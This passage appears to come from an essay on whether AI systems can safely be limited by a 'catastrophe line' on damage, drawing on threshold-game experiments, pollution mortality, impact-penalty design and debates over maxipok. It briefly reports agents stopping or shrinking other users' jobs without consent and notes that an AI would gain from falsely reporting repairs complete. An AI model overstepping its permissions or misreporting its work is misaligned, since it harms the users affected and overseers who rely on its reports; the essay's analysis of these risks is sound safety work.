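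Twenty groups knew they needed 150 chips, and 18 of them avoided the catastrophe. In both failures, a single person contributed far less than they had pledged. The other 20 groups knew only that the number would be between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Sixteen of them contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it, and all 20 suffered it. These groups contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, although their proposals averaged more than 165. In some groups the size of the loss was also uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference.

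Knowing the threshold's location matters so much because it changes each player's incentives. If everyone knows the threshold is 150 and nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the total for €6 and avoid a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying another €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment, which is less than the chip costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone would gain if all the players bought these chips, but no player gains by buying alone.

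Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If $X$ is each player's loss, $c$ the price of an expensive chip and $b$ the payment each player gets per chip, then self-interested players can sustain full cooperation only when the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

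$$\frac{X}{c-b} = \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8.$$

They tested three narrower ranges, with ten groups for each. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four groups guaranteed that they would avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With ranges of 140–160 and 135–165, every group failed.

Designers are unlikely to know where an AI catastrophe begins to within a few per cent, but a shared line could still work if the loss is large enough, because the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If each player stood to lose €150, the formula would give a tolerable range of about 158, so even the 100–200 range would be narrow enough. The loss from a real catastrophe might well be that large compared with what developers would give up through restraint. However, the experiments didn't test losses that large, and a developer's incentives depend on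 its own loss, which limited liability may keep small.

### Early warnings and agreed limits

Better information might arrive as the danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. Groups that contributed less than the threshold lost 90% of the money they had kept. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

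| What the group knew | Average contribution | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning significantly increased contributions. Its effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant, which may be because there were only ten groups of each kind. The warned groups' targets are more worrying for defenders of conservative lines. With the narrow range, $22 from each player would have made a group safe from catastrophe, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much. Most aimed for a total of about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of catastrophe. Hurlstone and colleagues note that these groups ignored the precautionary principle. Developers who agreed on a shared line might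 likewise set it at their best estimate instead of well below it.

An agreed line can restore a known threshold, because everybody can know exactly where it is even if the true catastrophe point is uncertain. But nothing happens to a developer who crosses it unless somebody attaches a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. A regulator could similarly suspend an AI whose developer exceeded its share of a common damage budget. The regulator would need to know how much damage each system had done, which may be difficult if several systems contributed to the same blackout.

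### How AI agents share a budget

The people in these experiments could discuss a target, but AI agents may find even this difficult. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that serves several users with a team in which each user has their own agent. In one of four simulated settings, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. The score was the total value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the highest total possible.

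| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent.

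The other three settings were a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings. Separate agents generally did worse there too, though the gap was sometimes small and the best remedy varied. In the booking tasks, agents often committed to an order before a colleague's message had reached them. Making them read their messages first fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs. Clinic teams did better than the single agent once they had stricter booking instructions.

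*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that agents mostly wasted a budget, which is different from exceeding a limit on harm. It reports that giving each of nine agents a different private number raised the average number of completed jobs, out of eight, from 6.00 to 7.25 for one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another. Giving all nine the same number helped the second model much less and made the first one worse. The agents' overall preferences hardly differed between the two arrangements, so the gain came from spreading out their choices within each group.

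If a lack of coordination leaves a shared damage budget unused, the only loss is some savings. But it could also be dangerous. Ten copies of one model might each find 100 left in the budget and all use the full amount at once. A central system would prevent this by reserving part of the budget before each plan begins, provided every developer used it.

### When damage brings catastrophe closer

So far the true catastrophe point has stayed at 1,000. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms can also make a society more fragile, until it collapses after an event it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in contrast to the "decisive" view that catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

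The argument begins with several AI systems that each cause limited disruption in one part of society. The disruptions spread to connected parts and reinforce one another. As they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make things worse. In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, AI has already worsened disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and computer security. A cyberattack then causes blackouts on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

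Suppose that on the grid, each dollar of unrepaired damage lowers the catastrophe point for the next event by two dollars, perhaps because hospitals wear out their generators and repair crews leave. After five plans with damage of 98, the point has fallen from 1,000 to 20, and the sixth plan is a catastrophe. If damage simply added up, a catastrophe would take eleven plans. A fixed line stays in place as the catastrophe point falls, so the margin between them disappears even though the designers originally measured it correctly.

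One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more connected, as the worldwide disruption from COVID-19 showed. These connections make a global collapse more plausible, but they also let unaffected regions send help, and the scenario doesn't establish which effect is stronger. Another objection is that the process is too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor how harms combine and to test the hypothesis with simulations. The need for this work also means that evidence for the hypothesis is still limited.

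Some accumulating harms might not register on an impact measure at all. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe an assistant that repeatedly reassures a user that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, but together they make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. If the measure scores every reply at zero, the total counted against a cumulative budget is also zero. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate and stress that repeated use isn't harmful in itself. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes a food and water specialist who warns that over-reliance on any one technology reduces resilience. Switching a farm to a single AI-recommended method might do no measurable damage until that method fails.

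### How fast recovery has to be

Societies also repair damage, and later events can undo earlier harm. Kasirzadeh allows for "local recoveries" within a general trend towards fragility, and Li and colleagues note that a later response can correct an earlier mistake. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how much people repair before the next plan.

Suppose each plan does damage $D$, and people repair a share $r$ of all outstanding damage between one plan and the next. The damage outstanding just after a plan then rises towards $D/r$. It never reaches the catastrophe point $C$ as long as

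$$r \ge \frac{D}{C}.$$

For plans right at the line, the share of outstanding damage that people must repair between plans is one divided by the margin, so a tenfold margin requires at least 10%. If they repair 20%, outstanding damage levels off at 500. If they repair 5%, it passes 1,000 with the fourteenth plan, only four plans later than with no repairs.

The requirement rises under less favourable assumptions:

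| Situation, with every plan at the line and a tenfold margin | Share people must repair between plans |
|---|---|
| One system, steady repairs | 10% |
| Each unrepaired dollar lowers the catastrophe point by two | About 18% |
| Damage slows repairs, which stop entirely at the catastrophe point | 40% when undamaged |
| Five systems acting in each period | 50% |
| Ten systems acting in each period | No rate is enough |

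The third row is closest to Kasirzadeh's claim that societies lose their capacity for self-correction. Its assumed repair rate falls linearly as damage accumulates. In the last row, ten systems do damage of 1,000 before anyone has time to repair it.

It also matters how fast the damage comes compared with how fast people repair it. If people repair half of the outstanding damage each year, one plan at the line each year is safe, because the damage levels off at 200. But that repair rate is only about 5.6% a month, so an AI that carried out a plan at the line every month would cause a catastrophe in the fifteenth month. If people can repair only a set amount each year, that amount must at least match the new damage. If they repair 90 a year while the AI does 100, the outstanding damage grows by 10 every year until it reaches the catastrophe point.

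For a single system that acts rarely, a 10% recovery rate seems modest, and recovery from ordinary equipment damage may well reach it. Recovery at that rate is less certain when many systems act quickly or when the damage is to trust and institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

A budget that resets every January in effect assumes that people have repaired all the damage by then. Designers could instead limit the damage outstanding at any time, so that the budget refills only as people make repairs. If the limit is 500 and people repair 20% of the outstanding damage a year, the grid's AI can do damage of 100 a year indefinitely. If repairs slow to 10%, it has to cut back to 50. Somebody other than the AI must check the repairs, since the AI gains from reporting that they are complete.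 An engineer can inspect a damaged transformer, but it is much harder to tell how much trust in official information people have regained.

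## The objection that large damage is costly even when it is not a catastrophe

Suppose the grid's designers have dealt with every problem raised so far. The line is well below the true catastrophe point, the harm forecasts are exact, no permitted plan carries tail risk, and people repair all the damage before the next plan begins. The AI will never cause a catastrophe, but it still trims maintenance and backup, because that saves $65 million and the $98 million in damage is under the line. The region ends up $33 million worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

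### Wei Dai's objection

The computer scientist Wei Dai argued that a system like this isn't safe enough for ordinary work. Dai thought what counts as a bad side effect in the real world is too complex for an impact measure to capture easily. Turner's attainable utility measure seemed to get around this by aiming to prevent only catastrophic side effects. But the AI might then do a great deal of lesser damage while inventing a better widget or making somebody more successful in life. People would have to reserve it for reducing existential risks, such as human extinction, where success would be worth that damage.

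The objection is that the damage may be out of proportion to the benefit. Causing $98 million in damage to make a better widget worth $10 million would be absurd. But if the same damage let an AI cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point, the gain would be worth $10 billion, about 100 times the damage.

Dai added that some approaches to AI safety aim for systems that are safe for general use and others for systems safe enough to use against existential risk, and that researchers don't always make clear which they mean. In another discussion, Turner said it would be "a bonus" if the measure made temporary harms less likely, but that this was "not the primary focus". The person Turner was answering found this odd, since people usually think of impact measures as a way to avoid side effects, and a temporary harm is still a side effect.

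### What defenders say the line is for

Defenders can accept much of this, because not all of them intend the line for ordinary work. The post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* responds to critics by saying that impact penalties aren't meant to be a complete solution. It suggests using them to limit AIs during testing, or to build early AIs that do one important task and give safety researchers more time. A penalty could also restrain an AI that is still learning what people want. Such an AI might begin with the laundry and the dishes, and take on bigger jobs as it gathered evidence. The fourth use is to help researchers think more clearly about related ideas. The article *low impact* also describes a low-impact agent as an AI for limited tasks. One such task might be a "pivotal act", a step in a larger plan to stop a dangerous AI from destroying the Earth.

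The tasks most clearly worth causing harm just under the catastrophe line may themselves have too much impact to pass the impact measure. *Low impact* points out that a successful pivotal act would change the future of many galaxies, and the designers wouldn't want the measure to count that against the plan. They would have to exempt the intended result, and then decide which of its further consequences to exempt as well.

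It may also be hard to restrict such a system to its intended use. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that he had become less excited about using impact measures for very advanced AI. Even if designers could reliably set the amount of impact, competing firms would be under pressure to raise it a little more, and he expected somebody to raise it too far. A firm whose AI stays under a catastrophe line would also have a reason to sell it for ordinary work, where most of the customers are.

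Turner also mentioned a more modest purpose, which is to stop a robot from breaking things while it does its job. A catastrophe line doesn't help with this, because a household robot could smash every vase in the house without coming near the line. Turner's measure discourages the breakage only because it penalizes impact at every level.

### A legal definition of catastrophe

Real definitions of catastrophe leave room for a lot of damage. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates developers of the largest AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

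- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes some risks, including those from information that is already public and from lawful federal government activity.

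An incident that killed exactly 50 people, seriously injured nobody else and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would therefore fall just short of the catastrophe line. At $10 million per life, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic, it would cost $1.5 billion. Two separate incidents that killed 40 people each would also fall short. A blackout that killed hundreds because a grid AI had cut the reserves with its operators' approval wouldn't count as a catastrophe either, since it isn't one of the listed kinds of incident.

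If designers used this definition as a catastrophe line, an optimiser could select a plan that killed 50 people because it saved slightly more money than a harmless one. The law uses the definition to determine which risks developers must assess and plan for, and doesn't make harm below the threshold legal. It also requires a developer to tell the state within 15 days if losing control of a model causes any death or bodily injury. Other laws on injury and negligence still apply. An AI whose only rule about harm is a catastrophe line has nothing comparable to discourage it from killing 50 people.

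### Deaths under an air pollution limit

Harm below a legal limit can add up to far more than harm above it. A well-studied case is fine particle pollution, or PM2.5, whose particles are small enough to get deep into the lungs. Until 2024, the US limit on the annual average was 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

In *Burden of Cause-Specific Mortality Associated With PM2.5 Air Pollution*, Bowe, Xie and colleagues (2019) followed 4,522,160 US veterans for a median of 10 years, during which about 1.6 million died. They compared death rates across counties with different PM2.5 levels, adjusting for age, race, sex, smoking and local conditions such as poverty. They applied the results to national death records for 2017 and estimated that PM2.5 was associated with about 197,900 deaths a year in the contiguous United States.

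This first estimate counted all pollution above 2.4 micrograms as harmful. A second estimate counted only pollution above the legal limit of 12 micrograms, which left about 2,000 deaths. The other 99% of deaths in the first estimate were associated with pollution the standard allowed, so bringing every county down to the limit would have prevented very few of the deaths.

This kind of study can't prove that pollution caused the deaths, because polluted counties may differ from clean ones in ways the researchers didn't measure. Bowe and colleagues checked for this by testing for two associations they didn't expect to find. Sodium in the air, which isn't known to be harmful, had little or no association with deaths, and PM2.5 had none with deaths from accidental poisoning. The veterans were also mostly older men, so the national figure assumes their results apply to everybody else.

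Larger studies have mostly found the same thing. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* (Boogaard, Crouse and colleagues, 2024) reviews three big projects in the United States, Canada and Europe. The American project covered 68.5 million people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and 27.1 million of them died. Mortality was 3% to 4% higher for each extra 5 micrograms of PM2.5. Among people exposed to 12 micrograms or less, the increase was 11% to 17%, depending on the statistical method, and there was no sign of a threshold below which pollution was harmless. The Canadian results are less clear, with higher mortality at exposures as low as 4 micrograms but no association in an analysis of only the people exposed to less than 10.

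The US Environmental Protection Agency lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. Its scientific advisers had all thought 12 was too high, but most favoured 8 to 10 while a minority preferred 10 to 11 (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). The agency later asked a court to strike down the new limit, partly on the grounds that its previous leaders had ignored the cost to businesses. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*). A limit of 9 should prevent some deaths, but if there is no safe threshold, pollution below 9 will still kill people.

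Regulators chose these limits to protect health. A line meant only to stop catastrophes would be much higher and would presumably allow more harm. But people get electricity and transport in exchange for the pollution, so deaths below a limit don't by themselves show that the limit is too high. That depends on whether the benefit of the last bit of permitted pollution outweighs its harm.

### When the benefits aren't worth the harm

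Suppose the grid's AI can choose any level of damage $h$, and that damage buys savings of

$$b(h) = 10\sqrt{h},$$

with both in millions of dollars. The first cuts save a lot and do little harm, while later ones save less for the same damage. The net gain is $10\sqrt{h} - h$.

| Damage | Savings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 71 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
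| 1,000 | 316 | −684 |

With the line at $100 million, the AI selects the plan at the top of the permitted range, where savings are highest. That plan has no net benefit, even though the margin is tenfold, because it only moves $100 million from the people who suffer the damage to the people who receive the savings.

The best level of damage is 25, for a net gain of 25. An extra dollar of damage adds $5/\sqrt{h}$ dollars of savings, which is one dollar at 25 but 50 cents at 100. Going from 25 to 100 therefore does 75 more damage for 50 more in savings. The AI still chooses 100 because its objective includes the savings but not the damage.

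A defender could reply that the designers should lower the line, and this works quite well here. The designers earlier needed a 71-fold margin to cover forecast errors across 1,000 plans, which puts the line at 14. At that level the net gain is 23, close to the maximum.

But the best level of damage depends on the task. If damage of $h$ saved only $2\sqrt{h}$, the best level would be 1, and even a line at 25 would allow a net loss of 15. If it saved $40\sqrt{h}$, the best level would be 400, and a line at 25 would lose more than half of the possible gain. An AI that does many kinds of work would need a different line for each, and its designers would have to know how much each task was worth to set those lines.

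### Charging for harm below the line

The usual remedy is a penalty, which makes the AI count damage as a cost. If the AI pays a charge of $c$ for each dollar of damage, it maximises $10\sqrt{h} - ch$, and without a line it chooses

$$h = \frac{25}{c^2}.$$

A full charge of $1 leads it to 25, the best level. The same charge would lead it to the best level on the other two tasks, as long as the line allowed that level, so the designers wouldn't need to know the savings in advance. The outcome is much worse if they set the charge too low.

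| Charge per dollar of damage | Damage with no line | Damage with a line at 100 | Net gain with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| $1.00 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| $0.75 | 44 | 44 | 22 |
| $0.50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $0.15 | 1,111 | 100 | 0 |

If the charge is half the true cost, the AI goes back to doing damage of 100, the same as with no charge. At 15% of the true cost, an AI without a line does damage of 1,111, which is past the true catastrophe point. Charging twice the true cost loses only a quarter of the net gain. Designers who aren't sure of the right charge should therefore set it too high rather than too low.

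This is the argument for keeping both a line and a charge. The charge stops the AI from doing damage that isn't worth it, and the line prevents a catastrophe if the charge is far too low. A line alone acts as a charge, like the earlier limit on average damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) also describes this correspondence. Here, the limit of 100 corresponds to a charge of 50 cents, half of what the damage costs.

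The line is a weaker safeguard when harm is undermeasured, because the same error weakens both the charge and the line. Suppose the measure records only 15% of the true damage. A full charge on recorded damage is then only 15 cents per dollar of true damage, and without the line the AI would cause $1,111 million of damage. The line stops it when recorded damage reaches $100 million, but by then the true damage is $667 million. The tenfold margin keeps this below a catastrophe, but the net loss is still about $408 million. If the measure recorded less than a tenth of the damage, the AI could cause a catastrophe despite both the charge and the line.

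Designers who use an abstract impact score also have to find the right charge by trial and error, since nobody knows how many dollars a unit of impact is worth. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful charges can be very small. Even if designers start with a high charge and lower it in steps, as Turner advised, a single step can turn an AI that does nothing into an unsafe one. On the grid, lowering the charge from 35 cents to 15 would raise the damage from 204 to 1,111 if there were no catastrophe line. When the measure is in dollars, the right charge is one dollar per dollar of damage.

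The grid's operators may not want to set it that high, because a full charge cuts their savings from $100 million to $50 million and most of the benefit goes to other people. This is a version of the competitive pressure Turner described. The pressure would be weaker if the operators had to compensate everyone for the damage, because the plan at 25 would then leave them $25 million better off, while the plan at 100 would leave them with nothing.

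### Why the charge has to reflect human values

A penalty works in this example because the designers have already decided how bad the damage is. A value-agnostic measure scores the amount of change instead, and penalizing change can make the harm worse.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant, where it is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible reactions produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others produce toxic waste. If the reaction that produces the least waste by mass happens to be toxic, the penalty pushes the AI towards it. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a high penalty shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost, because that is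 also a change.

*Low impact* illustrates the same problem with the example of an AI that cures cancer. People notice that they are healthier and the death rate falls, which are large changes that nobody wants to prevent. It would also be a large change if the cure went on replicating until it consumed the biosphere. An AI that penalised every departure from the world without the cure might even kill people to bring the death rate back up. To tell good changes from bad ones, the AI needs to know what people value, and the reason for measuring impact was to avoid needing that knowledge.

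A catastrophe line can work with a crude measure that only separates catastrophes from useful plans. But to deal with Dai's objection, designers need a measure that also gets the smaller harms roughly right, and Dai thought such a measure would be too complex.

A rough estimate of the harm may be enough. In the grid example, any charge between 75% and 150% of the true cost keeps at least 88% of the possible net gain. Designers who priced damaged equipment and lost business but left out a quarter of the harm, such as people's anxiety about the next blackout, would still do far better than with a line alone. But this assumes that the harm they left out rises and falls with the harm they priced. If the AI can cut costs by a method that causes only unpriced harm, it has a strong incentive to switch to that method, as the chemical plant does when it chooses a small amount of toxic waste.

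Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, found a way to derive a charge without stating people's values in advance. They define a negative side effect as a loss of potential value under the true objective, which the AI doesn't know yet. At each step there is a probability $p$ that people will tell it. Until then, the best the AI can do is maximise

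$$\bar R(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s^{\varnothing}) - V^*_R(s)\big].$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward in state $s$ across all the objectives people might turn out to have. $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the AI could achieve from that state if the true objective were $R$, and $s^{\varnothing}$ is the state it would have reached by doing nothing. The AI is therefore penalized for reducing what it could achieve once people correct it. The weight of the penalty depends on $p$, the chance of correction. It is 1 if $p$ is 50% and about 0.11 if $p$ is 10%.

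Designers still have to choose the list of possible objectives. They can avoid assumptions about values by generating the objectives at random, but then every state has the same average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that in this case the AI's choices depend only on what it will be able to do after the correction. That protects against permanent losses, but harm just under the catastrophe line is often temporary. A week-long blackout might spoil food, close businesses and cost people $98 million, yet leave the AI as able to pursue any objective afterwards as it was before. The AI's penalty for causing the blackout would therefore be close to zero.

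An AI could also learn about values from people as the need arises. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt the AI to ask its designers for feedback, and *low impact* similarly proposes that the AI show its operators the largest effects of a plan. The grid's AI could ask before doing any damage above 10, for example, so that people would have to judge only the plans it was about to carry out. They would need to know what kind of damage each plan does as well as how much. The chemical plant's operators would probably approve releasing one tonne of waste instead of ten if nobody told them that the one tonne was toxic.

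## The view that only existential catastrophe matters in the long run

Penalizing an AI for lesser damage makes sense only if that damage is worth preventing, and on one view it hardly ever is. Humanity could last for millions of years and spread far beyond the Earth, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a disaster that people recover from would barely affect how many future people there are or how good their lives are. This is the strongest reason to disregard harm just under the catastrophe line, because it applies however large that harm is.

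Suppose the future could hold 100 trillion lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10 trillion would then save ten lives on average. At the earlier figure of $10 million per life, that is worth $100 million, slightly more than avoiding the $98 million in damage from trimming maintenance and backup.

### Bostrom's rule

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A recession in one country is local and "endurable", while a genocide is local and "terminal". An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship that never ended could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived it.

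Bostrom described the worst disasters of the past, including the Black Death and both world wars, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He thought they were tragic for the people they hit but didn't much change total human happiness or suffering, or determine what would become of the species. He therefore suggested that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He named this rule maxipok.

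If designers follow this view, they set the catastrophe line at existential catastrophe, far above legal lines such as California's. An AI that dropped all the grid's reserves and did $1.5 billion in damage would fall far below that line. Harm just under it could include billions of deaths. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom thought that even an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction, and that humanity could survive a pandemic that killed 95% of people if some groups quarantined in time.

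Bostrom didn't think such harm was acceptable. He wrote that a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style state lasting ten years, would be extremely horrible even though humanity could eventually recover. He also offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims other than preventing existential catastrophe.

Maxipok also gives less support to catastrophe lines than it seems to. If $98 million in damage is negligible beside the whole future, so is the $65 million that the grid's operators save by causing it. The view therefore gives no reason to accept the damage for the savings. It could justify the damage only if the AI were reducing existential risk, and Dai thought people would have to reserve such systems for that purpose. A line also treats all the plans beneath it alike, while a follower of maxipok would reject a permitted plan that made a later existential catastrophe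 even slightly more likely than the alternative did.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that this singles out existential risk, because many other actions might also affect that potential. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this criticism in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI.

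They compare an action $x$ with a baseline $b$, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, with the value after a catastrophe set at zero. The action's total effect is then

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b).$$

The term $(P_x - P_b)\,K_b$ is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The other term is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse.

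The main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons capable of killing everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the surviving future has a value of 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, and the net effect is −0.04. A follower of maxipok would still form the world government, because it removes the extinction risk.

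The result depends on the figures, and above all on how long the loss lasts:

| Extinction risk removed | Loss of value | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5%, permanent | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 1% | 0.5%, permanent | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 5%, permanent | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 5%, for 1,000 years out of a billion | 0.01 | −0.00000005 | About 0.01 |

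Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, defines an existential catastrophe as one that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. A permanent 5% loss isn't itself an existential catastrophe by that definition.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok depends on a claim they call Dichotomy, which says that possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other very good, with little probability in between, and that no action can move the future outside them. If every surviving future were worth between 0.999 and 1, the world government could lower the future's value by at most 0.001 through its effect on the trajectory, and removing a 1% risk of extinction would easily outweigh that loss. Bostrom had made a similar point, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and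 very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

### Three defences of the two clusters

Bostrom suggested that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. A civilisation that achieved 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. There is also an economic argument. As people get richer, their appetite for goods for their own enjoyment tends to level off, while their wish to do good may not. In a very rich future, even people who cared only slightly about morality might therefore spend most of their resources on it.

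MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Rich people might also have selfish desires that never level off, such as wanting to live as long as possible. Others might spend their fortunes on a mistaken morality, for instance by building endless temples to their god.

The weakest part of the reply is that these examples show that convergence could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Even so, the defenders need to be very confident in convergence. Suppose that, with probability $q$, civilisation converges on the best course and the world government's harm disappears. The expected loss is then $0.05(1-q)$, which is smaller than the gain of 0.01 only if $q$ is above 80%. Someone who thinks convergence is as likely as not should still reject the world government.

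Another defence is that value has an upper limit which a good civilisation would easily approach. On such a view, the value of an outcome might be

$$V = f\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big),$$

where $v_i$ is person $i$'s wellbeing and $f$ always increases but levels off, as the function $\tanh$ does. If a world of a hundred billion very happy people had total wellbeing of 2 on this scale, its value would be about 0.96. A world ten times as large could add only 0.04. This fits a common intuition, since few people would give up such a world for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

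The defence works only if the limit is low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that the present world isn't already near it. MacAskill and Assadi add that if the universe contains many other civilisations, people on Earth can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is nearly a straight line, so the limit would hardly affect what they should do.

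Their strongest objection is that a lower limit on badness is very implausible, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. If only goodness has a limit, bad futures can range from slightly bad to almost unimaginably bad, so futures no longer fall into two clusters. There are roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach, and people or machines could fill all of them with suffering, while a single happy solar system would already be close to the upper limit on goodness. Even a tiny chance of that much suffering could then outweigh the good in a happy solar system, so it might be best to promote extinction.

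A defender could reply that badness has a limit too. MacAskill and Assadi argue against this mainly from an intuition about very large numbers, and they accept that similar intuitions about goodness might be wrong. But the defender would then have to say that, past some point, it hardly matters whether more people are tortured.

The remaining defence of this view is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy "valorium". If so, a civilisation that made anything else would be nearly worthless compared with one that made valorium.

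The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. But people's perception of light, sound and weight tends to grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some research suggests the same for pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. They remain agnostic, partly because humans didn't evolve for happiness and other beings might be capable of far more of it.

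They argue that even if valorium is that good, different groups may divide up space, and only some of them might produce it. The value of the future would then depend on how much each group controlled. If the groups that produced valorium ended up with 29% of the resources instead of 30%, about 1% of the possible value would be lost without any existential catastrophe. This argument also counts against convergence, since some groups might never converge. It is less persuasive if one group or one AI takes control of everything, because the outcome might then be all or nothing.

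MacAskill and Assadi's more general objection is that nobody knows which of these theories is true. Averaging a two-cluster forecast with one in which futures vary continuously gives a forecast without two clean clusters. They admit that this is too quick, because the stakes might be higher if the two-cluster theory is right. In the world-government case, suppose convergence has a 50% chance and the future is worth ten times as much if it happens. Removing the 1% risk is then worth 0.055 on average, while the permanent loss of value averages only 0.025, so forming the world government is the better choice after all.

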